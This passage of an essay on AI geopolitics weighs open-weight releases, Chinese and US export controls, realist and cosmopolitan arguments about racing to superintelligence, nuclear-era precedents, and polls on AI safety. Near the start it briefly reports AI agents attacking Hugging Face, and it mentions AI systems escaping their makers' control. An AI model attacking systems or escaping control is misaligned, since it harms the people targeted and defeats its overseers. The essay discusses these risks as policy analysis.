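The consequences depend on how well people can defend themselves. A model that finds software flaws also helps defenders, who can often fix a flaw within days. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team's requests for help. His team used an open Chinese model instead. Defense is slower in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. A government could therefore reasonably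 accept more risk from open models in hacking than in biology, though old equipment in hospitals and power stations will stay vulnerable whether or not it does.

A country that releases a dangerous model also exposes its own citizens. The attacker who breached South Korean banks with a Chinese model could have used it against Chinese banks. National security and everyone's safety therefore conflict less here than in a race for superintelligence, where a state may hope to gain great power by taking the risk. But a government may still underestimate the danger while its companies are winning customers, and poorer countries with weak defences would suffer most from its mistake.

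### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licences. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

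The exemption for public technology makes sense, because requiring a licence would not remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The simplified licences matter more. They could let Beijing stop a dangerous model before release, which would protect other countries as well as China. But they could also be a formality that lets Chinese models keep spreading while the controls protect techniques Beijing wants to keep from rivals. The outcome will depend on whether officials check models for biological and hacking abilities before approving their release.

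The United States had the opposite priority in its one attempt to control weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not open-weight ones, as King & Spalding explains. Closed models had historically been more advanced, so the rule was a reasonable way to protect a lead, but it did not restrict models that terrorists could download for free. The government never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights. Neither country has yet adopted an export rule designed mainly to stop the release of a dangerous open model.

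### The case for openness

Open models let safety researchers examine them in ways that secure laboratories restrict, and check one another's results without a company's permission. This is especially useful across borders, because a Chinese expert who would never get into a secure American laboratory can study an American open-weight model at home, and an American can do the same with DeepSeek. Researchers can get most of this benefit from older models, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the newest ones.

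Openness can also spread power. Delangue told the Security Council that he was less worried about powerful AI than about a few companies and countries controlling it. His company's business depends on open models, but the worry is serious. A hospital or government that has downloaded a model can keep using it no matter what a foreign supplier decides.

Publishing a model's weights spreads power less than it seems to, because running the model takes chips. Anyone could download a model capable of AI research, but the United States could run far more copies of it than Kenya, and strict chip controls would widen that gap. Governments worried about concentrated power could give more countries access to computing without publishing the most dangerous models.

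National security and the safety of humanity both favour releasing a model when tests show that it adds no serious danger to what is already available. Testers have to remove the model's safeguards first, because attackers will. Both goals favour withholding a model that could help an amateur kill a great many people, because no market share would compensate a country for a pandemic that reached its own cities. The goals conflict over models that mainly endanger other countries, such as one that can break into old industrial equipment that the developer's own country has replaced. A developer could first offer such a model as a monitored service and publish the weights only after other countries had had time to repair or replace the vulnerable equipment. The developer would lose some customers to any rival that released a similar model immediately, so the United States and China would each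 find the delay easier to accept if the other adopted it too.

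## Does realism require putting national advantage first?

A country that delays a model, warns a rival or admits inspectors gives up some advantage, and the rival may give up nothing in return. The best-known arguments against such concessions come from realism, a school of international relations which holds that states must provide for their own security because no authority stands above them. Realists call this condition anarchy and agree that it makes states wary of each other, but they disagree about how much power a wary state should want. According to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, defensive realists think states seek power until they feel reasonably secure, while offensive realists think states keep seeking it until they dominate their surroundings.

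### The case for superiority

The leading offensive realist is John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. In a 2006 interview published in *Conversations in International Relations*, he derives his theory from five assumptions. States live under anarchy, they want to survive, they all have some ability to attack, they act rationally, and none can be certain of another's intentions. Kenneth Waltz, whose work most later realists build on, thought the first two were enough to explain why states compete. Mearsheimer disagrees because states that knew they all wanted only to survive would have nothing to fear from one another. But a leader who reads a rival correctly today cannot know what the rival will want in 20 years. If the rival turns hostile, the threatened state has nobody to call for help, so a state is safest when it is too strong for anyone to attack.

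Liu, Zhao and Yang (2024) report in *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong* that Mearsheimer thinks AI may change how states compete, as nuclear weapons did, but that only a higher authority could end the competition. In a June 2026 lecture in Athens, transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalled warning decades ago that the United States should not help China rise and should keep it as weak as possible. In AI policy, that advice supports strict chip controls, closely guarded methods and the longest possible lead.

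Offensive realism does not favour every race. Mearsheimer accepts that enemies can cooperate, citing Cold War arms control agreements. He wanted to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, but he opposed the 2003 invasion because he expected it to be worse for the United States than containing Iraq. An offensive realist could reject a crash programme for superintelligence on the same grounds if it seemed more likely to end in disaster than in superiority.

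The theory also covers only states. Mearsheimer says it has no place for a terrorist group such as al-Qaeda, and it has no place for an AI system that has escaped its makers' control. Superior power can deter a hostile government from attacking, but deterrence does not prevent an accident in that government's laboratory. The argument that strength brings safety therefore covers conquest but not loss of control over AI.

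Even when the danger is conquest, uncertainty about other states' intentions is not enough to support Mearsheimer's conclusions. Slenzok (2025) argues in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* that Mearsheimer's assumptions about intentions, survival and rationality are either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions. For example, nobody can be certain what Britain will want in 2050, but the United States does not try to keep Britain weak. Uncertainty justifies some precautions, and how many a state should take depends on how likely the danger is and how burdensome the precautions are.

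### Why superiority can backfire

Defensive realists count a rival's reaction among the drawbacks of seeking more power. In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), Mearsheimer writes that Waltz expected states to seek somewhat more power than their rivals but never recommended war to get it. Waltz also thought that a state could have too much power, because others would arm and combine against it.

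Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, set out two conditions that determine how badly one state's defences threaten another. The first is whether attack is easier than defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The second is whether others can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor gives itself away by what it buys. The two conditions produce four kinds of world, shown here with hypothetical examples from AI:

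| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first. *Example: a race for superintelligence, if the winner could disarm everyone else* | Each side gains more security than it takes from the other. *Example: general-purpose models, if they help people fix software more than break into it* |
| **Attack and defence look different** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can show restraint and get some warning. *Example: stocks of vaccine, if AI-designed pathogens spread faster than doctors can vaccinate* | Peaceful states have little to fear. *Example: backups and isolated networks, if attackers rarely get past them* |

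The first condition determines whether an arms race dies down. Suppose a state needs only 50 cents of defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on arms, and the rival then responds in the same proportion. An extra $1 billion leads to further increases of $500 million, $250 million and so on, and total spending rises by only $2 billion. If offsetting each dollar took $1.50, each increase would be larger than the last. No one knows the figure for AI, and it probably differs between hacking, biology and conventional war.

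AI does badly on the second condition because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Governments can still do many things that are hard to mistake for preparations to attack, such as repairing old software, stockpiling vaccines and studying how to keep models under control, and a defensive realist would start with these.

Leaders act on what they believe about attack and defence, and they may be wrong. Jervis points out that before the First World War most governments expected a short war that would reward whoever struck first. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. If leaders had known this beforehand, he argues, even Germany could have made itself secure without attacking. Governments that now expect the first superintelligence to decide everything could repeat this mistake, though they could also be right.

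Later work complicates Jervis's scheme. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) model two states and find that both do best when defence has a strong advantage. As attack gets easier, their welfare falls and then rises again, so a shift towards attack is not always harmful. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) argues that a state can safely reveal peaceful motives only when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. If defence is much easier, even aggressors buy defensive weapons, and a peaceful state has to make large concessions to distinguish itself from them. AI seldom meets Montgomery's conditions, so neither Washington nor Beijing should expect a few gestures to reassure the other.

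Charles Glaser, another defensive realist, treats restraint as one of several ways for a state to protect itself. In *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003), he writes that a rational state should consider building weapons, holding back to avoid provoking a rival, and creating international institutions that expose cheating, and then choose whichever makes it safest. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, he accepts that a build-up is sometimes the best way for a state to achieve security.

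Mearsheimer's main reply, in *Realists as Idealists* (2011), concerns the first state to follow this advice. He grants Glaser's theory for the sake of argument, along with the defensive realists' view that great powers have often behaved recklessly. That first state would then be restrained among reckless ones. It could not count on deterring them, since they misjudge the balance of power, or on allies, who may arrive late or not at all. Its best protection would be to become much stronger than everyone else, and it might even have to consider a preventive war. Mearsheimer admits that this would make the reckless states feel more threatened and behave more aggressively.

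This is a good argument against one country disarming alone. It is less convincing for AI accidents, because one country's superiority could make them more likely if a reckless rival cut corners to catch up.

### When destruction would be shared

Some realists concluded in the 1950s and 1960s that nuclear weapons had changed the national interest. One was John Herz, who had given the security dilemma its name in 1950. In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), he argued that people had accepted the authority of states because states could protect them behind a "hard shell" of borders and fortifications. Bombers and missiles could now fly over the shell, so even the strongest state could not protect its territory. Herz thought each nation's interest in surviving had therefore merged with everyone else's. He later conceded that nation-states were proving more durable than he had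 expected.

Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, helped persuade Americans that states pursue interests defined as power. By the early 1960s he had decided that all-out nuclear war could not serve as a tool of policy, because no national aim could be worth the destruction. He came to think that controlling nuclear weapons required a political organisation above the nation-state, though he doubted that people felt enough loyalty to one another to sustain it.

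Daniel Deudney turned this concern into a general theory in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that the security people need depends on how much harm they can do to each other across borders. Separate states can live safely under anarchy when that harm is small, but once people can destroy each other quickly, anarchy itself becomes dangerous and security requires binding limits on every state. Deudney's model is the early United States, whose members gave up much of their power to make war on one another while keeping the central government weak. He does not want a world government with a monopoly on force, because it could oppress everyone.

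On this view, a single world project to build superintelligence would be nearly as worrying as a race, since whoever ran it would have no equal in power. An agreement that let several governments each inspect and block dangerous projects would fit the theory better. Deudney's argument shows why people need such limits, but the need does not guarantee that anyone will create an institution to impose them. Nuclear weapons have existed for more than 80 years, and governments still have not created such an institution for them.

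Waltz had an answer to all three. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he accepts that a theory stops applying once the conditions it assumes have changed, but argues that new weapons leave anarchy, the absence of a government above states, in place. He also thought nuclear weapons had made the great powers safer, since each could retaliate, so none dared attack. Jervis partly agreed. He compared the ability to retaliate to a strong advantage for defence, and noted that the United States was spending less than 1 percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

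Deterrence may well have kept the peace during the Cold War, though luck probably helped. Deterrence could also discourage a government from using AI to start a war. But it works only on someone who can choose not to attack. Nobody chooses to lose control of an AI system, and an escaped system might have nothing a government could threaten to destroy. Waltz's reply to Herz is therefore much weaker when applied to loss of control than to nuclear war.

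### The plan to share the atom

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. A committee headed by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, had asked a panel to draw up the plan. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the panel, and J. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the technical thinking. The panel doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because many of the steps for making power plant fuel are also used to make bomb material. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving countries only the safer work.

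In Jervis's terms, this would have made attack and defence look different. A government caught enriching uranium would have broken the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also have spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have plants of their own and time to respond.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and said the United States would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that a ban and the destruction of all bombs come first. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and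 the plan failed. Soviet scientists had started their first reactor a few days earlier.

Hatz summarises two explanations. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs. The Americans would still have known how to build more after destroying the ones they had.

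An offensive realist would say that the plan never had a chance, because Stalin could not trust the only nuclear power to disarm and Washington could not trust him to stop pursuing a bomb. A defensive realist would blame the terms more, since each side had to take a large step before it could see whether the other would follow. Jervis recommends dividing a big exchange into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Herz or Deudney would say that the plan was based on a correct understanding of the danger, and its failure led to an arms race that peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the 1980s.

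The offensive realists explain 1946 best, because Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme the previous August and probably would not have stopped it on any terms the United States would accept. They have more trouble explaining why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and limited their missile defences four years later. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the 1968 treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

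This suggests that China will reject any AI agreement that freezes an American lead. But the United States now leads by months, whereas in 1946 it had a nuclear monopoly. Both countries are already exposed to each other's AI systems and to those of third parties, which puts them closer to 1968 than to 1946. The 1940s also offer some encouragement. As Hatz reports, Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

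### Sears's three cases

Nathan Sears, who proposed the idea of existential security, finished a dissertation shortly before his death in 2023 that compared three cases: the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. According to *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page that reproduces his summaries, he asked why states keep failing to take extraordinary action against dangers to all humankind.

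In each case, Sears looked at how leaders described the danger. They could present it as a threat to humanity or as a matter of national security, with a rival state as the enemy. He thought that three things influenced which description won:

- how stable the balance of power was
- which domestic groups had influence, and what they wanted
- what leaders believed about the threat

He found that success depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed. Attempts failed when the powers feared each other more than the shared danger.

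The biological weapons treaty came closest to success, but it owed a lot to self-interest. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and gained little from biological ones. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Three cases are too few to show how much each of the three influences matters. Sears's finding also partly supports the realists, who would expect fear of a rival to win. But it differs from Mearsheimer's theory by giving weight to domestic politics and leaders' beliefs, both of which can change much faster than the balance of power. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds that no attempt to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to all humanity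 has succeeded. That is a demanding standard, though, and governments have cut the number of nuclear warheads by more than four-fifths since the 1980s without ever putting humanity first.

### The dilemma as Chinese scholars describe it

Mearsheimer has many readers in China. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, says his ideas are received more warmly in China than among American academics, who often dismiss them as too deterministic. But several Chinese AI specialists whose views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from May 2026, reason more like Jervis. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that talk of an AI race increases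 mistrust and gives developers the wrong incentives.

These arguments suit a country that is behind, since it gains when the leader stops trying to pull further ahead. That is a reason to check them against other evidence, but Jervis, writing in the United States, made the same argument about a rivalry in which his own country was at least as strong as its opponent.

Cai also wants both sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, and says China would not accept a passive role in rules that the United States defined alone. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan. An American government that wants Chinese cooperation would do better to write the rules with China, even if it could write better ones alone.

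### What if the rival cheats?

A realist's strongest objection to cooperation is that a cheater may gain a lasting advantage. Grieco (1988) argues in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that believers in international institutions underestimate how much anarchy reduces states' willingness to cooperate. States worry about being cheated, and also about a partner that keeps its word but gains more than they do. In most agreements, the victim of cheating can retaliate or withdraw, but neither would help if the cheater had secretly built a superintelligence that could defeat every army.

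Soviet cheating on biological weapons went on for nearly two decades and brought no lasting advantage, largely because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet programme also killed at least 66 of the country's own citizens when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Short technological leads did not decide the Cold War either. Jervis recalls that advocates of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought catastrophe almost certain if the Soviet Union got it first. The United States tested one about three years before the Soviet Union had a comparable design, but that lead did not give it dominance. These cases suggest that a few months' cheating is unlikely to bring a decisive advantage, but none of them involved a technology that could speed up its own development.

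The strongest realist reply starts from Mearsheimer's own premise that states want above all to survive. A state that does not survive cannot defend any other interest. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues, in the case of nuclear weapons, that ignoring humanity's survival defeats the central purpose of national security. A realist who accepts this argument has to count every way the state could end, whether or not an enemy causes it.

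Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing carries a 10 percent chance of a global catastrophe and a 5 percent chance that a victorious rival subjugates the country. Restraint carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and a 9 percent chance that a rival cheats and subjugates the country. A state that cared only about survival would choose restraint, because its total risk would be 11 percent rather than 15. But if cheating were harder to detect and the chance of subjugation under restraint rose to 14 percent, the total would be 16 percent and the state would race. It would then be following realist advice while accepting five times the risk of global catastrophe that restraint carries.

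Realism therefore requires a state to put its own survival first, and to put national advantage first only when that is the best way to survive. Better inspections and measures that limit what a cheater could gain can make restraint safer. Jervis thinks states find it much easier to trust others when they could withstand being cheated. A country could keep chips and researchers ready to resume work quickly, protect its power grid and nuclear forces against AI-enabled attack, and agree to restraint in short stages. If these preparations cut the chance of subjugation in the second example from 14 percent to 10 percent, restraint would again be the safer choice. But a large reserve of idle chips can look like preparation to cheat, so each country would have to let the other see how large its reserve was and whether anyone had switched it on.

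## Does equal concern for all people require putting the species first?

A realist government counts harm to foreigners only when that harm affects its own country's security. Cosmopolitans, who hold that every person has equal moral weight whatever their country, think this leaves out most of what matters. Mikalsen (2019) sets out three elements that the philosopher Thomas Pogge finds in every version of cosmopolitanism: individual people, rather than groups, are what ultimately matter; every living person matters equally; and each person matters to everyone, not just to compatriots. Mikalsen sees no necessary conflict between cosmopolitanism and a world of sovereign states.

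Philosophers have drawn demanding conclusions from the idea in different ways. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, and that it makes no moral difference if the child is far away. Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that fair rules for the world are the ones people would choose if they did not know which country they lived in. Pogge emphasises the duty not to harm people, which he thinks rich countries break when they impose unfair international rules on poor ones. For AI, these ideas support the following argument:

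1. Every person counts equally, whatever their country.
2. A global AI catastrophe would fall on people everywhere, including those who had no part in causing it.
3. A state that counts everyone equally may not expose others to a grave danger merely for its own advantage.
4. Therefore, a state may not raise the risk of a global AI catastrophe merely for its own advantage.

Beitz's test shows why the conclusion is attractive. Someone who did not know their own country would have about a 1 in 25 chance of being American and a 1 in 6 chance of being Chinese, so they would have little reason to accept more danger to give either country the lead in AI.

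The argument is hardest to apply to a state that races to avoid conquest, because it isn't merely seeking an advantage. In an earlier example, racing carried a 10 percent chance of global catastrophe and a 5 percent chance of subjugation, while restraint with weak inspections carried chances of 2 and 14 percent. If the state is the United States, racing lowers the risk of subjugation for 330 million people by nine percentage points, which spares about 30 million people on average. It also raises the risk of catastrophe for the world's 8.3 billion people by eight points, which means about 660 million more deaths on average if the catastrophe kills everyone. An impartial observer would choose restraint unless subjugation was more than 22 times as bad as death. Self-defence can justify some danger to bystanders, but hardly this much relative to the harm it prevents.

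### What future generations add

So far the argument has covered only people alive today. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

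Nick Bostrom put numbers on this idea in 2013. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, about 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length could be lived. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a one-in-ten chance that AI with the wrong aims would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century.

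Anyone who accepts these figures has an overwhelming reason to put the species first. But they also seem to justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk, and the argument from them depends on a disputed view of ethics. Some philosophers think that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that never existing is not bad for anyone.

Most of the conclusion holds even if future people are not counted, since all 660 million deaths in the example were of people alive today. Leaving future people out mainly reduces how much delay is worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, with future people included, cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by more than ten million years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, then counting only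 people alive today, a one-point cut in the risk would be worth a delay of about 14 years, or less than a year and a half if AI could prevent nearly all of them.

Someone who cares equally about everyone alive could accept a small risk of catastrophe to get medical benefits sooner. This is a reason to develop AI quickly, but not a reason for one particular country to lead, because a patient gains as much from a drug discovered in Shanghai as from one discovered in Boston.

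### Do citizens come first?

Most people think they owe more to their fellow citizens than to strangers abroad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) distinguishes strict cosmopolitans, who give fellow citizens no extra weight, from moderate ones, who accept special duties to fellow citizens alongside duties to everyone.

In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, Miller (2005) defends such special duties. He thinks national communities are valuable in themselves, partly because a shared identity helps people pursue democracy and social justice together. He also thinks special duties are part of what makes a nation a community. He objects that the common cosmopolitan claim that nationality is "morally arbitrary" begs the question.

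*What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin 1988) accepts special duties to compatriots but derives them from general duties to everyone. If a hundred people on a beach all swam out to save one drowning person, they would get in one another's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty is an assigned share of a duty that everyone has. Likewise, each state is responsible for its own citizens because this is an efficient way to look after everyone. Goodin therefore concludes that general duties can override special ones.

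Miller and Goodin would disagree about how much a rich country owes to poor ones, but their dispute matters less for AI catastrophes because Miller also thinks nations have a duty not to harm outsiders. Goodin points out that international law is sometimes stricter about harm to foreigners than about harm to citizens. A government may let a factory's fumes damage its own people's property, but not property across the border. American law at the time limited a nuclear operator's liability for an accident to $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada, international law would not have recognised that limit for Canadian victims. Losing control of an AI system is much more like causing such an accident than like giving too little foreign aid.

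Special duties would also have to be very strong to change the result in the example above. Even if subjugation were as bad as death, the US government would have to value each American more than 190 times as much as each foreigner for racing to be the better choice. The Chinese government, with 1.4 billion citizens, would have to value each of them about 39 times as much.

Officials may reply that their mandate comes only from their own people. That is a good reason not to spend a national budget as if it belonged to the world, but it does little to justify endangering people in other countries, because citizens cannot give their government a permission they do not have themselves. Similarly, a company's directors work for its shareholders, but they may not poison a river to raise profits.

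A related objection is that binding international limits would violate a people's right to govern itself. But a race to superintelligence also denies people a say, since most of those it endangers cannot vote in the countries that are racing.

The mandate objection is stronger when restraint leaves a country's own citizens in serious danger. Voters may not forgive a government that accepts a higher risk that they will be subjugated for the sake of people elsewhere, even if that choice could be ethically defensible. Inspections that make restraint safer for citizens therefore matter to cosmopolitans as much as to realists.

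### Could protecting the species lead to tyranny?

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) contains the best-known argument for much stronger global control. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many that were mostly beneficial and some that were mixed, but never a black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks this is partly luck. If people could have made nuclear bombs at home from glass, metal and a battery, some of them would soon have destroyed cities.

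Bostrom argues that today's world could not survive such a discovery, because states cannot reliably stop every individual who wants to do harm, and no one can reliably make states cooperate. The remedies would be far more effective policing, far stronger global governance, or both. At the extreme, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly. He presents this as a way the world might survive certain technologies, not as a proposal for today, and acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse it.

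The danger of abuse is serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that John Rawls and others feared a world state would easily become despotic, with no competing power left to end its rule. AI surveillance could make that state even harder to overthrow.

A permanent world tyranny would itself be a global AI catastrophe, so anyone who puts the species first has to count it as a risk. If extinction and permanent tyranny were equally bad, a global authority that cut the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 1 percent but created a 6 percent chance of permanent tyranny would make the world less safe.

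How much control the world needs depends on who can build dangerous AI. As long as frontier training takes enormous data centres, inspectors can watch a few dozen sites and leave everyone else alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that better methods will, in the long run, let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Inspecting a few sites would then no longer be enough, and Bostrom's argument for watching individuals would become much harder to dismiss. Governments can reduce the need for such surveillance by strengthening defences before then, for example with secure software and faster vaccine production.

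Cosmopolitans also have an alternative to a world state. In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, Pogge (1992) proposes spreading authority over several levels, from small local units to global ones, so that no single level dominates. For AI, an international body might have authority over only the largest training runs, while national courts and legislatures kept their existing powers. This would make tyranny less likely, though whoever controlled the permitted computing power would still need close watching.

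### The impartial case for a democratic lead

Equal concern for everyone can also be a reason to want one country ahead. If an authoritarian state's victory would be worse for humanity than a democracy's, an impartial person may prefer that the democracy win. This argument can support Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, agree that fear of enduring totalitarian rule is reasonable because superintelligence would be so useful for coercion and manipulation.

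This fear can change what an observer wants in the invented game from earlier. An observer who valued either side's victory at 100 wanted both states to be careful. If the observer instead values an authoritarian victory at 40, their values match those of a selfish democracy, so they too want the democracy to go fast against a careful rival.

The argument depends on how the rival responds. If going fast makes a careful rival go fast too, each side still has an even chance of winning, but the risk of catastrophe rises from 4 percent to 16 percent and the observer gets 58.8 points instead of 67.2. A race that the rival matches is therefore worse than mutual caution, unless an authoritarian victory would be far worse than extinction. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing to superintelligence yet, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep describing AI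 development as a race.

Going fast is also worthwhile only if the winner behaves well. Suppose the observer values an authoritarian victory at 60. Going fast then stops being worthwhile once the democratic winner has a 40 percent chance of turning out just as badly. Like Katzke and Futerman, Rendall and colleagues fear that the winner's own leaders could become dictators. They add that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. A country that is a democracy today may have no law that would keep its leaders from abusing such a system.

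How long authoritarian rule would last also matters, especially to people who give weight to future generations. Most dictatorships have eventually ended, and people can recover from one that ends, but not from extinction. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" leaves out this difference. An American may prefer death to Chinese rule, but has no right to make that choice for a farmer in Nigeria.

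The most difficult question is who decides which victory would be better for humanity. A sincere Chinese official could make the same argument with the countries reversed, perhaps pointing to American wars or the power of American technology companies. If each government believes its own victory would be better for humanity, both go fast, and they are back in the original prisoner's dilemma.

American statements do little to persuade Beijing that the United States would lead on everyone's behalf. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI and roll them out to the world. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as an ambition to compete over global norms, and describes the debate in Washington as being about preserving American dominance.

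People in countries with no frontier models may judge more fairly, since they would share the danger without any chance of winning. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Respondents most trusted AI models from their own country, followed by those from Japan and, just behind, the United States. China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. More than three-quarters of respondents said it was important to keep their data in their own country. The poll suggests somewhat wider support for American AI than for Chinese AI, but trusting a country's chatbot does not mean accepting that country's rule.

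The impartial case for a democratic lead therefore justifies some policies much better than others. It supports protecting model weights from theft, which can preserve a lead while lowering the risk of misuse. It gives little support to a crash programme for superintelligence, which would add a great deal of risk and probably provoke a response.

### What people say they want

If governments get their mandate from their own people, it matters whether those people would accept more danger in exchange for a national lead. Three recent American polls covered nearly this question. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a poll conducted for Fox News, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports on a Gallup survey, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a survey by the polling company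 Change Research.

| Poll | Who answered | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (Balara) | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage potential risks to the US, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | A national sample of US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
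| Change Research (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Whether to have stricter AI rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |

These majorities are large, but the questions were about domestic rules or risks to the United States, not danger to the world. Americans also favor leading in AI when doing so seems to involve no tradeoff. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, only 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important. That view was held by 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats.

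GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 2018 survey with questions closer to the real conflict. On average, Americans weakly agreed that the United States should try to work with China to prevent an AI arms race, even if it had to sacrifice some of its advantages. They also weakly agreed that it should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. Many had probably not settled on a view, and few had much reason to in 2018.

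Wording can change poll answers a great deal. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked about banning a local data centre. Support was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38 percent when the alternative had mandatory safeguards. A poll that offers only speed or safety may similarly exaggerate how much of a lead people would give up.

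The best international evidence is a survey that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

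Overall, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China the result leaned the same way but was not statistically significant. International rules were more popular than national ones in every country except the United States, where respondents had no clear preference, and China, where they preferred national rules. Citizens of the two leading AI powers, who have the most influence over the AI race, therefore seem the least keen on governing it internationally. Across the whole sample, though, support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare.

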